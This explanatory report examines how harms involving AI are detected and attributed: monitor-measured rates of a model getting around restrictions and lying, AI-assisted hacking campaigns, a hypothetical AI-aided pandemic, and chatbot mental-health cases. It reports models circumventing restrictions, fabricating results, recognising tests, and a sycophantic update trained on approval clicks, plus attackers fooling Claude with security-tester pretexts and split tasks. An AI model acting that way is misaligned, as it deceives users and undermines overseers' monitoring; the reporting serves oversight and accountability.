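Even very low rates of misconduct can add up to many cases. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. In a billion responses, that would mean up to 100,000 cases of getting around restrictions and up to 2,000 of clear dishonesty. Most would be trivial, but the figures include only what the monitor recognised, so the true rates could be higher.

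### How quickly a run can be stopped

Anthropic's August classifier is meant to act before any harm is done. When it recognises behaviour it should flag, it blocks the action before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person, without waiting for that person to respond.

False alarms do more harm when blocking is automatic, because each one ends a harmless task. With the figures from the example, a first filter that blocked everything it flagged would stop 100,000 harmless runs out of a billion. A developer can tolerate that in tests, where it can restart the run. It would be less acceptable if a customer lost eight hours of work.

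OpenAI gives human responders 30 minutes to rule out a severe alert before they must pause a run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI adds that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If both limits are met, output would stop at most a little over half an hour after a severe alert that is not ruled out.

The 30-minute rule matters far more than the 35-second switch. Responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping runs on 19 July, and a faster switch would have saved almost none of that time because the delay came before anyone decided to use the switch. The rule applies only to alerts that staff class as most severe, so an alert like the port sweep in June could still be missed if they rated it lower.

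There is much less evidence about how well these systems perform. Developers can measure halt time in a drill, but the share of failures that a monitor misses is much harder to measure, because they have to know about failures the monitor did not see. They can plant fake failures and count how many set off an alert, but real failures may look different. Monitoring results are also harder to interpret when models recognise tests. Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests of Haiku 4.5 for that reason (quoted in Willison, 2025).

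For now, both companies are relying on a simpler measure than monitoring: keeping some agents off the live internet, so that they cannot send a tip to the police whether or not anyone is watching. Anthropic cut off its internal evaluations five weeks after it announced the new classifier. The police tip came before the classifier, so this does not show that the classifier had failed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

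## Cyberattacks by people using AI

Customers can use a released model to break into other people's computers, and cutting test agents off from the internet does not prevent this. Someone intends these attacks, and victims can easily mistake them for ordinary hacking. Investigators have to work out who attacked, whether they used AI, and whether the attack would have succeeded without it. Reports often merge these questions, although evidence that settles one may be useless for the others.

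### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins. (CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* mistakenly gives at least 30 breaches.)

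The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into tasks that looked legitimate individually. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. It does not identify the monitor or say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed. In the ten days after detection, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) credits the discovery solely to Anthropic's monitoring.

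The attackers' use of AI is the best-supported part of this account, because Anthropic had records of what they asked Claude to do. Its estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work is harder to assess. Anthropic bases the figure on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote back, which suggests it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. The requests came too fast for a person to type, so software must have been sending them. But an ordinary program can also send requests that quickly, so the speed does not show how many of the decisions Claude made.

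The percentage also depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so Claude's share would be around 96% if measured by time. Neither figure seems to include building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built this software and that it was the hardest part of the system. People also checked Claude's findings before the attack moved to its next stage. These checks were useful because Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

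Klein linked the group to the Chinese state because its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was further evidence he could not discuss. The working hours are weak evidence because any group could keep them. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details.

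Outside researchers objected to how little they could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with companies and research labs, which helps those organisations defend themselves but does not let the public test Anthropic's account. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

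Others doubted that the models could do so much. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who did not believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. That objection became much weaker within a few months, when researchers obtained another attacker's full working records.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

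Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, disclosed the breach in late February. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports the theft of a large amount of tax and voter information.

Gambit recovered the attacker's files from servers the attacker controlled. According to Check Point Research, the files contained 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that AI carried out, about five per prompt. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands. This measure is narrower than Anthropic's 80 to 90%, but researchers could get it by counting commands instead of inferring it from the pace of the work.

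Dragos, a company that specialises in the security of industrial equipment, also examined part of the evidence. It studied more than 350 files from an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* explains that most were malicious scripts that AI had generated, including a 17,000-line program written entirely by Claude.

None of this revealed who the attacker was. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracked, and accounts differ even on how many people were involved. Check Point Research describes a single operator, while Live Science refers to a small group.

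According to a news report excerpted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied. Anthropic banned the accounts involved after investigating Gambit's claims, which suggests that its own monitors had either missed the campaign or caught too little of it to stop it. A refusal is a sign that something may be wrong, but many refused requests come from people who are curious, confused or doing legitimate security work.

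### Minnesota's water systems

On a Monday morning in late July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the treatment plant was not working (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran*). Hackers had targeted the small computers that control pumps and valves in more than 30 of the state's municipal water systems. Utilities switched off the computers and sent staff to operate the equipment by hand, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*.

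A stopped pump is easy to notice, but other interference can be less obvious. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) notes that operators may see normal readings while someone is tampering with the system.

Within days, US intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran, then in a military conflict with the United States, was probably responsible. The federal government had not officially confirmed this by 4 August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* adds that investigators had considered whether someone was imitating Iranian methods to inflame the conflict. On 31 July, Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported in *Iran-style hackers shut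 down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that investigators had not established that the Minnesota incidents had a single culprit. By early August, attacks had been reported in at least 12 states, according to an ABC News count cited in Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*.

No investigator has publicly confirmed that the Minnesota attackers used AI, so the attack should not yet be counted as an AI incident. They may not have needed AI. An expert from Dragos called the targets "very low-hanging fruit" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), and American University's article describes the methods as typical of international cyberattacks. But an attacker might still use AI to get through a long list of easy targets quickly. Hitting more than 30 systems in two days suggests some automation,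 though an ordinary script could provide it.

### Who attacked, with what, and whether it mattered

| | Espionage campaign | Mexican breach | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked? | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Unknown | Iran suspected |
| Did they use AI? | Yes, from the developer's records | Yes, from the attacker's records | Unconfirmed |
| Would it have worked without AI? | Probably, with about ten skilled people | Perhaps, but much more slowly | Probably |

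In the Mexico case, investigators can list the commands AI carried out but cannot name the attacker. They have a suspect in the Minnesota case, but there is no public evidence that AI was used.

To identify an attacker, investigators compare infrastructure, targets and habits with those of known groups, and governments may add secret intelligence. Investigators also used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, warns that this sign is no longer reliable. In one case, a lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. AI can therefore make it harder to identify the attacker, even when investigators are certain that AI was used.

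The last row of the table is the most speculative, because nobody can rerun an attack without the AI. Anthropic calls the extra harm an attacker causes by using AI "uplift", and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth. None of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. Beaumont had criticized the 2025 report on similar grounds, calling the methods "off-the-shelf".

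Old techniques still take labour, however. Klein thought the espionage campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. Suppose, with partly invented figures, that ten people can attack 30 targets and break into four. One person might attack three targets and, at the same success rate, would expect 0.4 break-ins. If AI lets that person do the work of ten, expected break-ins rise from 0.4 to four, so nine-tenths of them are due to AI even though the techniques are old.

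A government could hire the other nine people, which a lone criminal usually can't do, so for a government AI may change the cost of an attack more than its outcome. Whether an attack would have succeeded without AI therefore depends partly on who the attacker was, and nobody knows who that was in the Mexico case.

The attack on the Monterrey water utility is more direct evidence. According to Dragos, the attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial control systems and had not set out to attack any. Claude identified on its own a server that might lead to the utility's control equipment, then tried to get in. Without AI, that attempt would probably never have happened. It failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the equipment.

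### Why victims seldom see the AI

Check Point Research found that the commands that reach a victim look much like the work of a skilled person. All the operations in its digest came to light through attackers' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. This is partly because an attack is recorded as ordinary hacking if the victim stops it and no one recovers the attacker's files or prompts. Victims can also wrongly assume that a person set out to attack them, as Hugging Face did.

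Malicious code sometimes contains hints that its author used AI. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, on a Russian campaign that targeted travellers through hotel Wi-Fi, describes a script with unusually consistent style and detailed comments. Microsoft concluded from this only that the author "might have" used AI to write it. The same report states without hedging that the group used AI to support a significant portion of its operations, and it thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. It does not explain how Microsoft knew this, but information from the two companies' logs would account for the greater confidence.

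Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had found. The number of abusive accounts they missed is unknown.

A developer's logs can also be misleading. Claude may claim to have stolen a working password when the password is useless, so the developer needs the victim's help to confirm what happened. The account that sent the requests may also belong to someone innocent. In a case from Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so tracing the requests to the account would have led to the customer rather than the criminals.

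Each developer has less evidence of an attack when the attackers spread their work over several AI services. In Mexico, Claude was used for the break-ins and GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data, so neither developer had the whole record. OpenAI's part might have looked like ordinary office work on its own. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* mentions another attacker, identified by Amazon, who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries. Developers could reconstruct such a case by comparing records, but one of them would first have to notice something worth asking about.

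If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, investigators have only the attacker's own files to work from. Gambit had only such files in the Mexican case, so its evidence might have been just as good if the attacker had used an open-weight model. But that evidence depended on the attacker keeping the prompts and leaving them where researchers could get them, and a more careful attacker would have done neither.

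Known cases therefore overrepresent attackers who were careless or chose a closely monitored service. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would have had good reason to use a private model instead of Claude, and suspected that the group wanted the publicity. The group may instead have thought Claude was the best tool and expected not to be caught.

### Reasons to hide misuse and reasons to publicise it

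A developer that finds criminals using its model has reasons to keep quiet, since the news may frighten customers and attract lawsuits. But publishing makes the developer look vigilant, and a story about an AI doing the work of a team of hackers advertises the model's abilities. Security researcher Daniel Card called the 2025 report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online. After the September 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the media repeated Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions.

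Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. Its 2025 report also argued that Claude's abilities made it crucial for cyber defence and encouraged security teams to try AI, which Anthropic sells. The report was probably not purely promotional, though, because it also disclosed that attackers fooled Claude by posing as security testers and that Claude made up some of its results.

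The selection of cases is a bigger problem than fabrication. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it had found, so they can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic also says it found no malicious hacking on its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, and points to their safeguards. That may be true, but outsiders can't tell whether there was no misuse or Anthropic failed to detect it.

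Gambit sells security services and had its own reasons to want attention, but its account is easier to trust because it let Dragos examine some of the files. Anthropic could similarly let an outside firm read the logs of the 2025 campaign in confidence, much as OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research staff read its agents' transcripts.

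## Whether a pandemic started with AI help could be traced

An outbreak leaves patients and samples, which don't show what software anyone used, whereas investigators of a cyberattack may find server logs or the attacker's own files. Nobody knows of a pandemic that started with AI help, so this case is hypothetical. But years of investigations into outbreaks that people caused or may have caused give some idea of what to expect.

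To trace a pandemic to AI, investigators would need to establish that the outbreak was unnatural, find where it began and who was responsible, and show that AI materially helped those people. A laboratory accident counts as unnatural here, even if nobody had altered the organism that escaped.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Their explanation was believable because the region's livestock had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution and animals were dying south of the city that spring. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

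The meat explanation survived for years. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that two Soviet physicians presented it in the United States in 1988, and that the research team members who attended found it plausible but wanted more evidence. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had earlier doubted the American accusation. According to the National Security Archive, this was partly because an American professor living in Sverdlovsk in 1979 had noticed nothing extraordinary. In 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party during the outbreak, as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". The chairman of Yeltsin's disarmament committee then expressed doubt about that account.

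The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so when Meselson and colleagues visited in 1992 and 1993, they reconstructed the outbreak from other evidence. They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, and added details from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. Then they mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April 1979. Sixty had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

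Some apparent exceptions helped to date the leak. Nine of the patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the southern part of the city, but five of them had attended army reserve classes at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever again that month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April, though they could not tell what the staff had been doing or what had gone wrong.

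This is excellent detective work, but it took 15 years and depended on a change of government. It also depended on anthrax not spreading from person to person, which meant that nearly every victim had breathed it in somewhere along the plume. In a pandemic, most patients catch the disease from other patients, often far from where it started, so only the earliest cases are much help in finding the source.

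### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. Investigators had the envelopes, so they soon knew the outbreak was deliberate.

Investigators took more than eight years to close the case of the 2001 anthrax letters. In February 2010 the Justice Department announced that it had concluded Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, acted alone. By then investigators had interviewed more than 10,000 people and carried out 80 searches. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) puts the effort at 600,000 work hours, or roughly 300 years of full-time work for one person.

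The result is still open to dispute. Ivins died in July 2008, so the FBI acknowledged that the government would never present its case in court. The National Research Council, which reviewed the science at the FBI's request, found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from. It did not examine the other evidence and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

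The investigators had the attack material itself and only 22 patients, advantages they might not have in a pandemic. If someone released a contagious virus without announcing it, doctors would first see an unfamiliar illness and might not suspect a crime for months.

### The dispute over COVID-19

Almost seven years after the first known cases of COVID-19, experts and governments still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. The first recognised cluster was in Wuhan, a Chinese city with both a market that sold live animals and major coronavirus laboratories. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes why the evidence from the market has not settled the question. Researchers found the virus there, including around wildlife stalls, but the samples can't show whether infected animals or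 infected people brought it in. Several early patients had no known contact with the market, and nobody has definitively identified an animal that passed the virus to people.

In June 2025 an expert panel convened by the World Health Organization concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested SARS-CoV-2 had spread to people from animals. WHO (2025) said that every hypothesis had to remain open because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale, or information about work and safety at the Wuhan laboratories. WHO's director-general said that neither WHO nor the panel had seen the intelligence reports that some other governments had also compiled, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

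Access to secret intelligence does not seem to produce agreement either. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* reports that the FBI and the US Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory incident, while the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies thought a natural origin more likely. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, but with "low confidence" and without new intelligence, according to AllSides' *New CIA assessment claims COVID-19 virus 'probably' came from Chinese laboratory* (2025).

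Politics has since made the question harder to settle. In 2026 the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies said research in Wuhan was "now widely viewed" as the source of a leak that started the pandemic (ODNI, *Press Releases 2026*, 2026), but the files it released at the time did not prove a leak. Virologists who favour the market explanation have complained of "conspiracy theories" (AllAfrica, *How Conspiracy Theories About Covid's Origins Are Hampering Our Ability*). As recently as November, Kamb (2026) reported a fight over whether the US government could release more of its records (*Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

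COVID-19 is the closest of these cases to the hypothetical one, because it was a real pandemic and investigators could use modern genetics from the start. They still haven't agreed even on the first finding. Investigators looking into AI's part would probably also have trouble getting records, because AI companies as well as governments would decide what to release.

### What a genome can reveal

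Genetic evidence is best at identifying an organism and its close relatives. Scientists quickly identified the bacteria in the anthrax letters as the Ames strain, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981 and had since been shared among laboratories around the world. They also looked for signs of genetic engineering and concluded that there had been none. Their first check was necessarily incomplete, but full genome sequences later strongly supported this conclusion.

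The letters were still a deliberate attack, so a finding that nobody engineered an organism does not show that an outbreak was natural. Dhawan and colleagues add that genetic comparison alone may miss a laboratory origin, because some laboratory work leaves a genome that looks natural.

A virus's genome can be suspicious because it has changed too little, since viruses pick up mutations as they spread. The influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 closely resembled strains from 1949 and 1950, suggesting that it had been stored in a freezer. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been a laboratory accident, and Western scientists avoided the subject to protect cooperation during the Cold War. A laboratory accident became a widely accepted explanation only around 2009, more than 30 years after the outbreak.

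A match between an outbreak virus and a laboratory strain can mislead investigators. In 1995 the virus in an outbreak of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease of horses and people, was identical to one that a local laboratory used in diagnostic tests, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped. They reconsidered after a nearly unchanged form of the virus caused further outbreaks between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with it. The virus may be able to persist in nature with very little change, although nobody knows how.

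To identify the laboratory, investigators need samples to compare. The FBI collected Ames samples from laboratories in the United States and abroad, then tested them for four mutations found in the mailed anthrax. The results were consistent with the anthrax coming from one flask at Ivins's laboratory. The National Research Council judged this link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere.

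The FBI's instructions for the collection were too vague to ensure that every laboratory prepared its samples the same way, and one of the disputed samples came from Ivins, who later became the suspect. The council also thought that the FBI could have done more to measure how well its genetic tests performed, and without better measurements it is hard to know how much confidence to place in a match.

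A measured success rate would apply only to laboratories like those in the test. Suppose, hypothetically, that a method identifies the right laboratory 90% of the time when that laboratory is in its reference collection, and that the collection covers half of an organism's possible sources. The method would then identify the right source only 45% of the time. When the source was missing from the collection, the method would find no match or wrongly identify a laboratory whose work looked similar. The main worry about AI in this area is that it could help people who have never done such work, and no collection would contain earlier samples from them.

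Genetics can also narrow down the possible sources of an outbreak without identifying the exact one. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England. The strain no longer circulated in nature, and only that site was authorised to keep the virus. But two organisations there used the strain, and each blamed the other.

Dhawan and colleagues compiled warning signs, such as unusual strains or locations and earlier safety problems, from seven outbreaks linked to laboratories. They present these signs as reasons to investigate, not as proof of origin. Because the list draws only on those outbreaks, it can't show how many natural outbreaks have the same features.

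Old samples may become more informative as methods improve. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, obtained a genome from tissue that pathologists had preserved 37 years earlier. But a conversation with a chatbot leaves no trace in tissue, so better sequencing will not recover one that a company has deleted.

### Showing that AI helped

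The pathogen's genome may contain no sign of AI. Someone who learned a technique from a chatbot could make the same organism as someone who learned it from a textbook. Investigators would therefore have to look for evidence of AI help in records of what people did.

A developer's logs could be very good evidence. If an unusual detail from one of the model's answers turned up in a suspect's notes, it would strongly link the conversation to the suspect's work.

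Even if investigators prove that someone consulted a model, the model may not have materially helped. The user may already have known the answer or ignored it, or the answer may have been wrong. To judge how much difference AI made, investigators would need some idea of how much skill the attack required and what the culprit could have done without AI. The anthrax letters suggest that this could be hard to establish. The National Research Council could reach no significant conclusion about the skills of whoever had prepared the material, even after years of laboratory analysis.

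The conversation may also have been deleted before anyone looks for it. MIRI notes that, under their current policies, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably keep a conversation for a long time only if they had classified it as dangerous. Safeguards that fail to detect and block a dangerous request may also fail to flag it for retention. A developer could reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for keeping a conversation than for refusing to answer, though students and scientists with innocent questions would lose some privacy.

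Someone might also spread questions over several accounts or, like the attacker in Mexico, over several companies' models, so that each conversation looks like ordinary coursework. Gomez and colleagues point out that finding such a pattern requires data from more than one developer, so competitors would have to share information about their users.

Developers may not want to look very hard for evidence that their models helped start a pandemic, because finding it would expose them to ruinous lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges. The procedure that Gomez and colleagues designed would escalate any case in which a model gave real help towards a biological weapon, whether or not harm had followed. A dated report that already existed when an outbreak began would be especially valuable for attribution.

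None of this helps if the culprit ran an open-weight model on a private computer, where the only record might be a chat history that they could delete. Investigators would have to identify the person before they could look for evidence of AI use.

### Why MIRI expects a pandemic to be a poor warning

People who discuss warning shots often mention a pandemic first, because nobody could overlook one. MIRI agrees that a pandemic would be vivid, sudden and unexpected, but doubts that it would work as a warning about AI. Researchers still haven't settled how COVID-19 originated or where the 1918 influenza began, and MIRI argues that ordinary epidemiology is even less suited to finding out whether somebody used AI.

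MIRI also expects governments to focus on vaccines and better preparation for the next pandemic rather than on AI. AI would probably help with both, and many people might want more of it as a result. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies continued to develop it.

The argument about attribution is persuasive if investigators have only the disease to study, but less so if they find the person responsible. MIRI's discussion is mostly about epidemiology and developers' records, with little on ordinary police work.

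### Arrests, devices and blame without proof

The investigation of the anthrax letters depended heavily on police work. In its reply to the National Research Council, the Justice Department defended the case by saying that "rarely does science alone solve an investigation". Investigators combined leads from genetic evidence with interviews, searches and documents.

Evidence of AI help would be far easier to find if investigators had a suspect's name. A developer could look up that person's accounts instead of searching billions of conversations for one that might concern an unknown organism. Police could also seize the suspect's phones and computers, which might contain conversations that the developer had deleted, or had never held because the model was open-weight. The breach of Mexican government agencies is an encouraging precedent, because researchers found more than a thousand of the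 attacker's prompts in recovered files.

A confession could also link the pandemic to AI, but investigators would need to check it. A defendant might exaggerate a chatbot's role to seem less responsible, or deny using a chatbot to protect accomplices who still had access to it. The culprit might also have died in the pandemic.

One recent case suggests that an arrest does not always establish whether AI helped. Gomez and colleagues describe an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison, which the authorities stopped before anyone was harmed. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology. The case went no further under the scheme that Gomez and colleagues tested. A single foiled plot is limited evidence, though, because a pandemic would bring far more pressure to find out how the culprit did it.

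The public might blame AI without waiting for any of this. MIRI's criterion requires only that people see AI as the cause. If reporters learned that a suspect had asked a chatbot about viruses, many people would probably blame the chatbot, whether or not its answers had been useful. People formed firm opinions about COVID-19's origin without proof, and 23 former members of WHO's expert panel wrote in *COVID's origins* (2026), an article in *Nature*, that politicisation and speculation showed no sign of easing (the University of Nebraska Medical Center carries an extract).

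Blame of that sort could lead to new laws, but AI companies would contest it, and people who already distrusted AI would probably accept it most readily. Solid evidence would be more likely to persuade everyone else, but it would become harder to get over time. The suspect's devices and many of the logs might still exist if police made an arrest within weeks. After eight years, the length of the anthrax letters investigation, records of the conversations could be long gone even if police found the right person.

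## Chatbots and mental health: harm spread across many users

Harm from a chatbot is far easier to overlook than a pandemic because it may appear as a suicide in one town and a psychotic episode in another, and doctors saw many of both before chatbots existed. The agent incidents of 2026 mostly began in companies' internal tests, but the chatbot cases involve released products with hundreds of millions of users.

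### An update that flattered everyone at once

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model at the time. It was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

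Part of the cause was a change in training. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on a mix of signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but no formal test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions. The A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy because its results partly reflected thumbs-up clicks, and OpenAI had trained the model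 partly to win users' approval.

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users began complaining within days. One Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), Willison mentions hearing from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

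OpenAI acted quickly because the fault was easy to see. Everyone received the same change at nearly the same time and could compare it with the previous week's ChatGPT and post screenshots. The screenshots could not show whether the flattery had hurt anyone, and OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people it harmed, if any.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, after months of conversations with an earlier version of GPT-4o. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found the conversations. If they had been unable to unlock the phone, or if he had deleted the chats, they might never have connected his death with ChatGPT.

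OpenAI had the conversations too, but a developer can't tell from its logs that a user has died, because someone who stops writing may simply have lost interest. The link came to light only when the family, who knew about the death, found their own copy of the conversations. In written answers to the US Senate, Adam's father, Matthew Raine, argued that OpenAI should not be able to keep such tragedies "a secret" (Raine, 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

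Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they accuse the company of making design choices that put engagement ahead of safety, and claim that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son while drawing him away from people who could have helped him.

OpenAI replied in November that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide (TechSpot quotes the passage). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to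 PC Gamer.

The 100 referrals support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT tried to get Adam to seek help, but they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger while his parents knew nothing about the conversations. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI said at the time that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

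Adam's history makes it harder to tell what would have happened without ChatGPT, but it doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Someone can be at risk for years and still die because of something that happened in the last few weeks. The best evidence of whether the chatbot materially contributed is the full record of his conversations with it, read alongside what else was happening in his life.

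OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the lawsuit quoted only "selective portions" of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

### The deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. Soelberg had posted videos of many of the conversations online, so reporters did not depend on relatives to find them.

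Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in December. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report the estate's claim that ChatGPT turned Soelberg against his mother over months of conversations instead of challenging his delusions and directing him to real help. Adams never used ChatGPT, so a search of her phone would have found no chats. The estate also says that OpenAI refused to release the full chat history, according to Canadian Lawyer's *ChatGPT encouraged matricide, claims San Francisco suit against OpenAI, Microsoft*. Soelberg's videos show only what he chose to post, and the missing conversations could help either side. OpenAI's first statement on the lawsuit did not address the merits of the allegations.

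According to the estate, ChatGPT told Soelberg that he had awakened it into consciousness and that names on soda cans were threats from his enemies. The subject of a delusion is weak evidence of its cause, since people with psychosis had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed. Even so, people readily suspect a chatbot when a delusion is partly about it. Better evidence would show whether Soelberg's beliefs became firmer or more dangerous after particular replies, which requires the dates of the conversations and a history of his illness.

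Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate case in federal court. OpenAI argued that it was too similar to the state case, but a judge let it proceed in April 2026, Courthouse News reports. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). A court could reasonably find that the same conversations contributed to one death but not the other.

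### Where the lawsuits stand

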